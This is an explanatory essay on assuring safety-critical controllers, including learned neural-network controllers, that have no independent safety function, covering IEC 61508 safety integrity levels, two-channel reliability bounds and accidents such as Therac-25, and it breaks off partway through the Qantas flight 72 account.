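# Assuring safety-critical controllers that have no independent safety function

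## Control systems with and without an independent safety function

A control system measures the state of a machine or process, compares it with the wanted state, and sends commands to actuators such as valves, motors or rudders to reduce the difference. Its control logic is the set of rules, mostly implemented in software, that turns the measurements into commands. In a chemical plant or power station, a second, separate system usually stops the process if the controller fails. Other machines have little or no independent protection against controller failure. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers and electrical signals replace the cables and rods between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, and if the computers send the wrong commands, the surfaces move accordingly. Automatic insulin pumps, automated cars and balancing robots are similar in this respect.

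Engineers have traditionally written control logic by hand from equations and a specification, but they can now also train it on data or in simulation. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), developers are already applying deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) to avionics, self-driving vehicles and mobile robots. How hard it is to show that trained control logic is safe depends largely on the consequences of an error, which differ greatly between a chemical plant and an aircraft.

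### A plant with a controller and a trip

In a closed vessel heated by an internal steam coil, the process controller reads the temperature and adjusts a steam valve to hold it at a set value. If the controller fails and leaves the valve wide open, the temperature and pressure rise. When the pressure reaches a fixed limit, well below the point where the vessel would burst, a trip closes a second valve in the steam line. With the steam off, the vessel cools by itself and is in a safe state, which is a condition that operators can put the system in and leave it in without harm.

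The trip is an independent safety function, meaning that it is separate from the controller and brings the system to a safe state, or keeps it there, when the controller fails. The idea comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, from which many industries derive their own standards. IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for a specific hazardous event (quoted in Ladkin, 2008, *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*).

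"Separate" here means that the trip has its own pressure sensor with its own connection to the vessel, its own logic (which may be no more than a relay), its own valve, and its own supply of power and compressed air. If the controller and trip shared any of these, a single fault could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), includes other possible common causes in *Control systems*, its guidance document for major-hazard sites, such as wiring routes, the surroundings of the equipment, and maintenance procedures and staff. For example, a technician could disable both the controller and the trip by miscalibrating their sensors in the same way.

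HSE warns designers not to assume that a control valve can shut off a flow completely, and says that actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip. The money saved by using the controller's valve for the trip would therefore not justify the added risk. Designers usually hold the trip valve open against a spring, so that a loss of power or signal closes it and leads to the safe state. The trip's task is also much simpler than the controller's, because it only compares one pressure with one limit, whatever the controller is doing.

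HSE distinguishes passive protective action, such as removing power, from active protection, in which something has to keep working. Examples of active protection are emergency cooling and a pump that injects a reaction inhibitor. Chemical reactions that produce their own heat often need active protection, because closing the feed valve does not stop the reagents already in the vessel from reacting, and losing the stirrer's blades can be enough to start a runaway reaction. A plant that runs these reactions can still have an independent protective system, but that system depends on water and electricity throughout the emergency, and HSE counts those supplies as part of it.

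### Why some systems have no such function

Some systems cannot be made safe by switching them off. Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues (2024) note in *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* that stopping all movement is likely to be a safe state for a production machine but perhaps not for a flying aircraft, a moving car or a heart pacemaker. The clearest case is an aircraft with an unstable airframe, which designers accept in exchange for agility or lower drag. Small disturbances in pitch grow unless the flight control computer corrects them many times a second, and without the computer the aircraft can go out of control before the pilot has time to react. Any backup for a failed controller would have to be another controller capable of flying the aircraft.

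Turning off an automatic insulin pump can leave the patient in danger. The pump's controller reads a glucose sensor under the skin and decides how much insulin to deliver. The most serious risk is an overdose, which results from the controller's normal function, delivering insulin. Stopping the pump prevents the next dose, but insulin already delivered cannot be removed and keeps lowering blood glucose for hours. A long stop creates the opposite danger, because people with type 1 diabetes need some insulin all the time. A guard could easily refuse enormous doses. However, some doses are right after a large meal but dangerous before sleep, and a guard would need much the same information as the controller to tell the two situations apart. A similar problem arises when harm occurs within a fraction of a second, as with a robot arm next to a person, because the damage may be done before a guard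 detects the error.

An automated car is difficult to protect with a separate safety function because that function would have to do much of the driving task itself. Braking is often the right response to trouble, so a separate function could in principle stop the car. To prevent a collision with a cyclist, however, it would have to detect the cyclist, estimate where the cyclist is heading, and work out whether the car's planned path crosses the same piece of road. The National Academies treat real-time perception and mapping as critical to the higher levels of automation, at which the car must cope with unmapped obstacles and road conditions. A safety function with cruder perception than the car's would miss hazards or brake for shadows. One with equally good perception would amount to a second automated driver, which would quite possibly miss the same hazards and would still depend on the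 same brakes and tyres. A separate radar that triggers emergency braking for a large object straight ahead covers some of the danger. Such partial protection is common in all these systems, but it is usually too narrow to support the safety claim on its own.

A single system can face more than one of these obstacles. The unstable aircraft has no safe state to fall back on, and any separate safety function would have to use the same elevators as the controller.

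### Degrees of independence

Several arrangements fall between a complete trip and no protection at all. The weakest is a limit inside the controller's software, such as a line of code that caps the dose of insulin. It catches an absurd result from the preceding calculation, but not a false sensor reading that yields a plausible dose. A frozen processor or corrupted memory can also disable the limit and the calculation together.

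Ladkin compares two airliners, one with a limit in the control logic and the other with a limit on separate hardware. Thrust reversers help jets slow down on the runway by turning part of the engine's exhaust forwards. On most modern types, deploying them in flight almost inevitably causes loss of control. The Airbus A320 family blocks the reversers in flight through conditions in the digital control logic, using signals that also have other functions. Ladkin thinks it inappropriate to call this a safety function, and prefers to say that the design of the logic satisfies a safety requirement. On the Boeing 767, a hydromechanical interlock physically prevents the reverser from operating while the landing gear is up and carries no weight, so a wrong electrical command alone cannot deploy the reverser.

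A separate hardware interlock can also fail. In May 1991 a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air 767 over Thailand, and the aircraft crashed. At the time, no one knew of any way the interlock could fail. Ladkin recounts that later tests showed the rubber seals in its hydraulics could grow brittle and shed particles, which could lodge in a valve and keep it from closing fully. An interlock therefore needs its own evidence of reliability, though that evidence covers a few valves and seals rather than the whole control logic.

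Klüver and colleagues describe two stronger electronic arrangements. In one, test equipment checks the working channel and can force the safe state through its own output, but faults in the working channel's input section can still lead to danger. The other has two full channels from sensor to actuator, each able to perform the safety function alone. This protects well against random hardware faults but poorly against design mistakes if the two channels are identical, because both will then probably fail in the same way under the same conditions. The remedy is diversity, which means using different circuits, software and developers for each channel.

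So the number of computers on board is a bad guide to whether a system has an independent safety function. HSE calls redundant control processors of the same design "extremely vulnerable to common mode failure". Three identical flight computers are redundant, but they do not provide an independent safety function, and three copies of one neural network would all give the same wrong command for the same input. The steam vessel's trip is at the most independent end of the scale because it is a complete second system that works on a different principle from the controller.

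Most control systems can be classified by asking what else would prevent harm if the controller's output were wrong. The case to consider is a plausible but wrong command at a bad moment, since a controller that has stopped working is comparatively easy to detect. Any sensors, logic, actuators or supplies that the safeguard shares with the controller do not count as independent. The safeguard must also act in time and leave the system in an acceptable state.

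If the controller fails, the steam vessel still has its pressure trip. The unstable aircraft has no other protection unless it carries a second, different flight control system. The insulin pump's wearer may be able to prevent harm by hearing an alarm or noticing symptoms and eating some sugar. HSE accepts people in this role, but it typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and allows one in a hundred at best, after exceptional care over alarms and training. Those figures are for plant operators at work, and someone asleep with a pump would presumably do worse. The automated car has airbags, and other drivers may brake or swerve. Because airbags reduce injury but do not prevent the crash or the damage to the car, Ladkin finds that they do not meet the standard's definition of a safety function. He proposes to treat them as an "honorary safety function".

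### Demand mode, continuous mode and the four SILs

The trip on the steam vessel works in demand mode, which means that it acts only when something goes wrong, and it may wait years before it has to. The dead man's handle in a train cab, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go, also works in demand mode. A flight control computer works in continuous mode and must act correctly all the time. According to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), IEC 61508 classes a function as low-demand if it faces less than one demand a year on average, high-demand if it faces one or more, and continuous if it runs as part of normal operation. The standard also applies to continuous control functions when safety depends on them, as it does in many machines and railway signalling systems.

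The two modes need different measures. Engineers measure a trip by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the function fails when called on. A continuous function has no separate demand, so they use its dangerous failure rate, which is how often per hour of operation it fails in a way that can cause harm. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range for both measures. High-demand functions use the same failure-rate ranges as continuous ones.

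| SIL | Low-demand mode: average probability of failure on demand | High-demand or continuous mode: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The columns are consistent if a year is taken as roughly 10⁴ hours. A function that has one demand a year and fails once in a thousand demands allows one hazardous event in a thousand years, or about 10⁻⁷ per hour. One failure in a thousand demands and 10⁻⁷ per hour are both the lower limits of SIL 2. These ranges are from the standard's second edition (2010). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third.

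Lundteigen explains that a SIL sets not only a target failure rate but also how strict the requirements are for hardware architecture, software development, procedures and tools, because the calculated failure probabilities leave out some kinds of failure. Some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic, but many railway signalling functions have it. Ladkin, writing about the first edition, objects that nobody has shown that a given development technique produces software with a given failure rate. If he is right, a SIL for software is better evidence of careful development than of the failure rate in the table.

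### The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour

The steam vessel's controller does not appear in the table because its owners do not rely on it for safety. They may leave it outside the standard's requirements for safety-related systems only if they do not claim too low a failure rate for it. HSE says the claimed rate "may not be less than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures/hour". That is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running, and it is the top of the failure-rate range for SIL 1. If a continuous control system needs a lower claimed rate to show that the risk is tolerable, HSE considers it to be providing safety functions and therefore safety-related.

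Under this rule, the safety argument must allow for a dangerous failure about every eleven years, even though a good controller may run for thirty years without one. *do control systems that place demands on a safety related system*, from the automation supplier Omron, reprints an IEC summary of the relevant clause. The clause requires owners to allow for a rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour and demonstrate that the controller achieves the rate they have allowed for. They must also identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and keep it separate from and independent of every safety-related system. HSE accepts operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry databases as support for the rate. It then treats the controller's failure as one of the events that start an accident, and never counts the controller as a measure that reduces the risk.

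This is enough for the vessel, because the trip provides the remaining protection, but it is useless for the unstable aircraft. (The safety argument covers how the figures for controller and trip combine.) A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates three million hours, and at 10⁻⁵ per hour it would suffer thirty dangerous failures a year with no independent safety function to protect against them. The control logic itself therefore has to be safety-related, at the highest safety integrity level (SIL). The National Academies give fly-by-wire flight control as their example of a SIL 4 system. Ladkin points out that certification of commercial aircraft demands catastrophic failures no more often than once in 10⁹ hours, which is the lowest rate that can be claimed under IEC 61508.

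The nuclear industry makes a similar distinction in different terms. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, separates "safety systems", which respond to a fault, from "safety-related systems", which do an operational job and also provide a claimed safety benefit. HSE and the IEC use "safety-related" for both. A controller with no independent safety function both does an operational job and carries the safety claim.

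### Learned controllers and assurance cases

Engineers set the behaviour of a learned controller, usually a neural network, by training it on data or in simulation. In a conventional controller, an engineer chooses the rule, for instance "open the valve in proportion to the temperature error", and tunes a few numbers in it. For a learned controller, the engineer chooses the network's structure, the data or simulator, and a numerical measure of success. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, of which large models have millions or billions, until the measure improves. In reinforcement learning, the method most specific to control, the algorithm tries out actions and receives rewards or penalties. The result is a policy, which maps observed states to control actions. Good performance in training does not guarantee good performance on new inputs. The National Academies add that existing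 methods have difficulty telling whether a new input resembles the training data, and that engineers cannot find the gaps in what a large network has learned by inspecting its internals. A small network that reads six sensors is easier to study than one that reads camera images, but neither design starts from a written rule that someone can check. HSE's guidance, which predates most of this work, already classes the use of a learning system for direct process control as novel and calls for an adequate assessment of the risks.

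An assurance case, often called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, the claim that steam heating will not burst the vessel might depend on two smaller claims: that the trip closes its valve at the set pressure, supported by test records, and that the trip shares no parts with the control system, supported by wiring and piping drawings. The argument holds only for conditions like those the designers considered, so the case must also state the operating envelope, the range of states and conditions for which it claims safety. The vessel's envelope can be stated briefly as a range of pressures, a maximum steam supply and a list of permitted contents. The unstable aircraft's envelope covers every combination of speed, altitude, loading and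 turbulence in which it may fly, and the claim is that the control logic gives acceptable commands in all of them.

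## What an independent safety function adds to the safety argument

The steam vessel and the unstable aircraft may be equally dangerous and have equally strict safety targets, but the aircraft's controller has to carry far more of the safety claim. To put numbers on the difference, suppose that failures of the controller may cause no more than 10⁻⁸ dangerous events per hour in either system. That is about one event in 11,400 years of continuous running. (Certification of commercial aircraft demands 10⁻⁹, but a single target makes the comparison simpler.)

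### Dividing the target between controller and trip

Suppose the vessel's pressure trip has a pfd of 10⁻³, so that it fails to act on one in a thousand of the occasions when the controller leaves the steam valve open. The controller may then fail dangerously at 10⁻⁵ per hour:

10⁻⁵ per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

The aircraft has no trip, so its control logic alone has to reach 10⁻⁸ per hour, a thousand times lower than the 10⁻⁵ required of the vessel's controller. Under IEC 61508, the vessel needs a trip at the strict end of SIL 2. Its controller needs no SIL, because 10⁻⁵ is the lowest rate that HSE lets owners claim for a controller outside the standard. The aircraft needs control logic at the strict end of SIL 3.

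The vessel's owners can accept a worse controller if they install a better trip, but only up to a point:

| Controller's dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them | Trip's permitted pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | no trip needed |
| 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 14 months | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻³ | 6 weeks | 10⁻⁵ |

A pfd of 10⁻⁵ is the lowest in the standard's table. A controller that fails every six weeks would also put the trip in high-demand mode, where the simple multiplication no longer applies. The owners therefore need some evidence about the controller even with an excellent trip.

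The multiplication assumes that each dangerous failure of the controller causes exactly one demand on the trip. An intermittent fault that repeatedly opens the valve would cause several. A fault that ruins the vessel's contents without raising the pressure would cause none, because the trip measures only pressure. Even a perfectly reliable trip would not prevent that harm.

The calculation also assumes that the controller and the trip fail independently, and a common-cause failure breaks this assumption. Suppose that 1% of the controller's dangerous failures have a cause that also disables the trip, such as a technician miscalibrating both sensors. These failures alone would cause 10⁻⁷ dangerous events per hour, ten times the target. The other 99% would add about 10⁻⁸, for a total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. A trip ten times as reliable would lower the total only to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. To keep dangerous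 events from shared causes to a tenth of the target, the owners would have to show that such causes account for no more than one in 10,000 of the controller's dangerous failures.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a February 2005 incident in which an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that the system rated as healthier sent the commands. That computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel level and could raise a warning, but the aircraft's warning logic blocked the warning unless both control computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. The crew declared an emergency and landed at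 Amsterdam. Although the fuel measurement was separate from the control computers, the pumping and the warning both failed because they relied on the same mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer.

### When one channel may be free of faults

Software from separate teams can fail on the same demands even if the teams share no parts and never talk to each other. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently, and theoretical work that explains the result by the difficulty of the demands. Suppose that one demand in a hundred is hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each then has a pfd of 10⁻³. If they fail independently within the hard demands, both fail on one in a hundred of them, which makes a joint pfd of 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the two pfds would have given 10⁻⁶,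 a hundred times too low. In general the joint pfd is

pfd of A × pfd of B + covariance of the two difficulty functions

where a difficulty function gives the chance of failure on each kind of demand. Assessors rarely know the covariance and have no easy way of estimating it. Different software can still be worth having. The Airbus fleets have flown for very many hours with diverse flight control software, apparently without a critical failure where Airbus used diversity. However, such a record comes only after years of operation, and does not show how much the diversity contributed.

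Littlewood and Rushby showed how to avoid the covariance when one channel is complex and the other very simple. They started from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that this code was free of faults, so the channel was required to have a pfd no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary channel is hard-wired and does much less, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design has no faults, and attach a probability to that claim.

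The argument starts from the fact that the system fails on a demand only if both channels fail. The simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect, meaning that its design contains at least one fault that would violate the safety requirement on some demand. The authors then assume the worst, which is that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex channel does. Whether the simple channel is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so for known values of the two probabilities, a failure of the complex channel on a particular demand gives no information about it. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

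P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(complex channel fails on a demand) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

The bound has no covariance term because the worst-case assumption already covers the hard demands. It applies only to design faults, so engineers have to account for hardware failures, such as a sticking valve, separately.

Assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and their doubts about the two may be linked. For instance, if the complex channel fails in a test, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood requirements that the simple channel shares. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one number, C, and assume that the whole system fails if they are justified. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B, where P_A is the estimated pfd of the complex channel and P_B the estimated probability that the simple channel is imperfect. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B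 = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels until P_A and P_B were 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly more than 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends the same value, 10⁻⁵, as the limit for claims about common-cause failures. Littlewood and Rushby leave open whether people should distrust claims of extremely low failure rates, or whether their own method is too crude because it combines real common causes and linked doubts in one number.

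They also derive a version for a controller that runs continuously, with a simple monitor to detect its failures. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most the rate from shared mechanisms plus the controller's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the controller's failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour and the probability that the monitor is imperfect is 10⁻³, the product is again 10⁻⁸ per hour, to which the rate from shared mechanisms is added.

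A second channel can also act when nothing is wrong. A false trip of the steam vessel spoils a batch at worst, but taking control from a healthy flight computer could endanger the aircraft. This is one reason Littlewood and Rushby think designs in which either channel can shut the system down are best suited to systems that have a safe state.

### Why a large network cannot take the simple channel's place

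Littlewood and Rushby think a probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ is credible for a simple and well-verified channel. The evidence would be a formal specification that captures the safety requirement, a proof that the software meets it, and tests with no failures. The proof alone is not enough because the specification may be wrong. The vessel's trip suits this approach because an engineer can write down its one rule and check every case. One failure in the final tests would invalidate the claim, and engineers would have to replace the channel.

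Engineers cannot make this argument for a large network. A network that misreads one test image in a thousand has a probability of imperfection of 1, so the bound gives it no credit, however useful it may be on average. Even if a network made no errors in its tests, engineers would have no written rule to prove it against. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, report that methods for guaranteeing robustness (that small changes in the input do not abruptly change the output) have so far worked only for relatively simple systems. These methods do not yet work for the object detector of a self-driving car, and even if they did, they would not show that the detector is accurate.

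A large network can still serve as the complex channel, or as the vessel's controller, since the argument uses only that component's failure rate. Whether a component qualifies as the simple channel depends on how thoroughly people can analyse it, so a very small network might conceivably qualify while a sprawling hand-written program would not. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, likewise restricts the bound to special cases in which one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

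### Popov's objections

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examined what happens when assessors combine these assumptions with operating experience. In his example, they start out 50% confident that the simple channel is perfect and then observe 5,000 demands. If neither channel fails, the assumptions remain conservative. But if the complex channel fails once and the simple channel copes, their calculated confidence that the simple channel is perfect rises to 100%, because the assumptions imply that an imperfect simple channel would have failed too. This is absurd, because catching the complex channel's failures is the simple channel's ordinary job. If the simple channel fails once, confidence in its perfection drops to zero, and the system is then treated as no better than the complex channel alone.

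How assessors record failures also matters. If they record only whether the whole system failed, a demand on which the simple channel failed and the complex one succeeded counts as a success. Their confidence in the system then rises, even though the failure disproves the claim that the simple channel is perfect. In Popov's example, recording only whole-system failures gave more optimistic figures even when neither channel had failed.

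The bound still holds despite these objections, because for given values of the two probabilities, assuming the worst can only overstate the chance of failure. Assessors go wrong when they treat that assumption as a fact about the channel and draw conclusions from it. They would do better to base the claim of perfection on analysis and to keep a separate failure record for each channel. Popov thinks the difficulties are probably not inherent in the idea of possible perfection, and calls for other ways of combining it with conservative assessment.

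### What evidence survives an upgrade

Suppose the vessel's owners replace the hand-written control logic with a neural network and leave the trip unchanged. The trip's test records, the analysis of its logic and most of its drawings remain valid, because none of them depends on how the controller chooses a valve position. The size of the valve and the steam supply limit how fast the pressure can rise under any controller. If the designers built the trip to cope with a fully open valve, the network cannot use that valve to place a harder demand on the trip.

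The owners still have to check how the network affects the trip. If they let it control a second heater, the pressure could rise faster than the trip's designers expected. An engineer might connect the network to the trip's pressure sensor because it may work better with more measurements, but that connection could create a common cause of failure. If the network saves energy by running closer to the pressure limit, the trip will act more often, and the operators may be tempted to raise the limit.

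How well the old evidence carries over also depends on what kind of evidence it is. A pfd estimated from tests is valid only for the mix of demands in those tests, which should match the mix in operation. If the old controller mostly failed slowly and the network fails suddenly, the tests may have included too few sudden demands. A well-supported claim of perfection is less sensitive to the mix, because it covers every demand within the specification. The vessel's owners would therefore prefer both a proof of the trip's logic and a test record for its valve.

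For the network, the owners need new evidence that it fails dangerously no more often than 10⁻⁵ per hour. The old controller's good record over thirty years does not count towards this, because it is little evidence of how different control logic will behave. But the target is modest, and the trip protects the vessel while the owners gather experience with the network.

If the designers of the unstable aircraft make the same replacement, they keep much less. They can reuse the airframe model, the sensor and actuator reliability data, the test rigs, and most of the hazard list and safety requirements, though a new kind of control logic may fail in ways that the old hazard analysis did not consider. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the work that follows the requirements into three tasks. Engineers have to show that the specification meets the requirements, that the implementation meets the specification,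 and that any part of the implementation that does not come from the requirements does no unacceptable harm.

All three tasks have to be done again for the new logic. With hand-written logic this would be expensive but familiar work. The first two tasks depend on a detailed specification of the logic's behaviour, which a trained network often lacks. The third is very difficult because no one can trace an individual weight to a requirement. The old logic's flight hours cannot replace this evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that predictions from past operation assume that the future will resemble the past, and they list software updates among the changes that can break this assumption. The designers therefore have to rebuild the evidence for the full 10⁻⁸ per hour with the new logic.

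Each retraining raises the same problem because it changes the parameters and may change the behaviour anywhere in the operating envelope. The vessel's owners could retrain their network every year at moderate cost if they repeated the checks on its failure rate and on the trip's independence. The aircraft's designers would have to reopen the central part of their assurance case each time.

### Guarding the learned part or assuring it

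Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on systems with learned components. In the dependability perspective, designers trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that check its behaviour and intervene. In the trustworthiness perspective, they seek assurance of the learned part itself through careful training, testing, internal restrictions and automated examination. Most real systems fall between the two, depending on how much the assurance case relies on the learned part.

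The strongest argument for guarding is that only a small part of the system then needs the highest assurance. Complexity causes faults and hides them, so safety engineers have long tried to separate critical functions from the rest and keep them simple. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is safe while it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can override the learned controller before the aircraft crosses it. The safety argument then does not depend on why the learned controller chose a bad course. Sometimes designers can change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track.

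Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) state the case more sharply in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They argue that engineers should pursue the safe use of AI rather than "safe AI". In their view, nobody knows in enough detail how the learned components work, so engineers should treat them as untrusted black boxes. They also argue that attempts to make these components trustworthy typically provide little credible assurance.

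However, this position is hard to sustain in its pure form, even for the steam vessel. If the owners gave the network no credit, they would have to allow for very frequent failures. With one dangerous failure a day, the trip could miss only about one demand in four million, a far stricter requirement than any in the standard's table for demand mode. The worked example is feasible because the owners credit the controller with a dangerous failure rate of only 10⁻⁵ per hour.

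The case for assuring the learned part is strongest where a guard is unavailable or too crude. If the airframe is unstable and only the network keeps it under control, the safety claim has to include the network, however difficult that is. A crude guard may also intervene late and abruptly, or miss hazards its designers did not provide for. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that more sophisticated perception could detect danger earlier and allow a gentler response. They think both perspectives have merit when applied well, but that work on trustworthiness often fails to assess the potential harm realistically. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can learn enough about the inside of a network to justify a failure rate.

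Bloomfield and Rushby also concede that some guards need machine learning. A guard for a self-driving car can use ordinary physics to check a planned path, but it usually needs a learned perception system to locate other road users. Bloomfield and Rushby call systems with such guards "unassuredly guarded", in contrast to systems whose guards use no machine learning and can be fully assured.

A learned guard can still reduce the risk, especially if its developers used different training data and a different design, but it is hard to say by how much. If two perception systems each failed once in 10,000 demands and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same demand once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that independence and no strong reason to believe in it, because some scenes are hard to interpret and both systems may misread them. A learned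 guard therefore cannot fill the role of the pressure trip in the worked example.

They propose arranging guards in layers, so that simpler or different components check a learned guard in turn, and the last layer is conventional and fully assured. In an upgrade of the unstable aircraft, the old control logic could serve as that last layer. If the designers keep it on board as a backup, much of the existing evidence for it remains useful.

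## Accidents and incidents where the control logic carried safety

Conventional control logic has a good record in aircraft and medical machines, but it has also injured and killed people when no independent safety function backed it up. The four cases here involve a radiotherapy machine in the 1980s, a Qantas airliner in 2008, a JetBlue airliner in 2025, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Engineers wrote all of the software by hand, so the cases are only indirect evidence about neural networks.

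### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. It gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries, according to the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and checked the software.

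The machine accelerated electrons to up to 25 million electronvolts and treated patients in two ways. For shallow tumours, it sent a weak electron beam directly at the patient, and magnets swept the beam back and forth to spread the dose. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays, and a metal filter evened out their intensity. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the electron position, neither the target nor the filter would be between the beam and the patient.

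AECL's earlier Therac-20 offered the same two treatments and also had a computer, but it kept mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that could block the beam. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and did not duplicate all the old hardware. It had no technical need to rely on software this way, because a radiotherapy machine, unlike an unstable aircraft, has a simple safe state with the beam off.

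The best-documented fault caused two fatal overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. It was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on the timing of several routines that ran side by side. The overdose came about in six steps:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays where the prescription called for "e" for electrons. She completed the other fields and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen, and the keyboard routine recorded that data entry was complete.
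2. The set-up routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays, including the high current, and began to set the magnets that steer the beam. This took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator saw her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line.
4. A delay routine, which ran several times while the magnets were being set, had the job of checking for such changes. It checked only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag at the end of its first run. It therefore missed any change that came later.
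5. Another routine, which positioned the turntable, read the corrected entry and chose the electron position. The screen also showed electron mode.
6. The operator switched on the beam, and the machine delivered the X-ray current with the turntable set for electrons.

The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later estimates put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rad, delivered in less than a second to a small area of his body. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading that suggested he had received too little. The operator was used to frequent harmless error messages, so she pressed the key to continue, and the beam struck him again.

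AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction after the first accident. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it by practising the correction until they could type it fast enough. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients with the machine before the first accident, and the fault became more likely to appear as the operators got faster.

The Therac-20's software had a related fault. At a teaching centre in Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped repeatedly whenever a new class of students started to use it, then stopped tripping for months. A physicist there heard about the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, Texas, investigated, and found that the students' unusual ways of entering data were causing the same kind of error. The error was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on.

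A similar software mistake harmed patients on one machine and blew fuses on the other. This is close to a controlled comparison, although the machines differed in other ways and nobody knows how often the fault occurred on each. The mechanism is clear enough to explain the difference in outcomes without statistics.

A second, unrelated fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine waited for the operator, a test routine ran hundreds of times and added one to a counter on each pass. If the counter was not zero, the software checked the turntable's position. The counter occupied a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" during one of these passes, while the turntable was in a third position meant only for using a light to align the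 patient. AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed non-zero value instead of incrementing it.

Both faults were small, but AECL's safety analysis gave it no reason to look for them. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a teaching account, points out that the first safety analysis left out the software, although the software had nearly full responsibility for safety. That analysis, from 1983, gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ for a computer failure that selected the wrong mode. But it considered only hardware faults and random disturbances as causes, on the assumption that testing had dealt with programming errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty microswitch on the turntable, changed the switch arrangement, and claimed that the new design was at least five orders of magnitude safer. Four more patients then received overdoses. AECL's eventual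 corrections in effect restored an independent safety function to the machine. They included a hardware circuit that could shut the beam off after a single pulse without relying on the software.

### Qantas flight 72

Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors. They thought most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled environmental conditions. Qantas flight 72 was an accident of this more common kind, because the flight control computers carried out the rule their designers had given them.

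On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply other systems with data such as speed, altitude and attitude, began to send intermittent false values. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the false values appeared in all flight parameters. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down.

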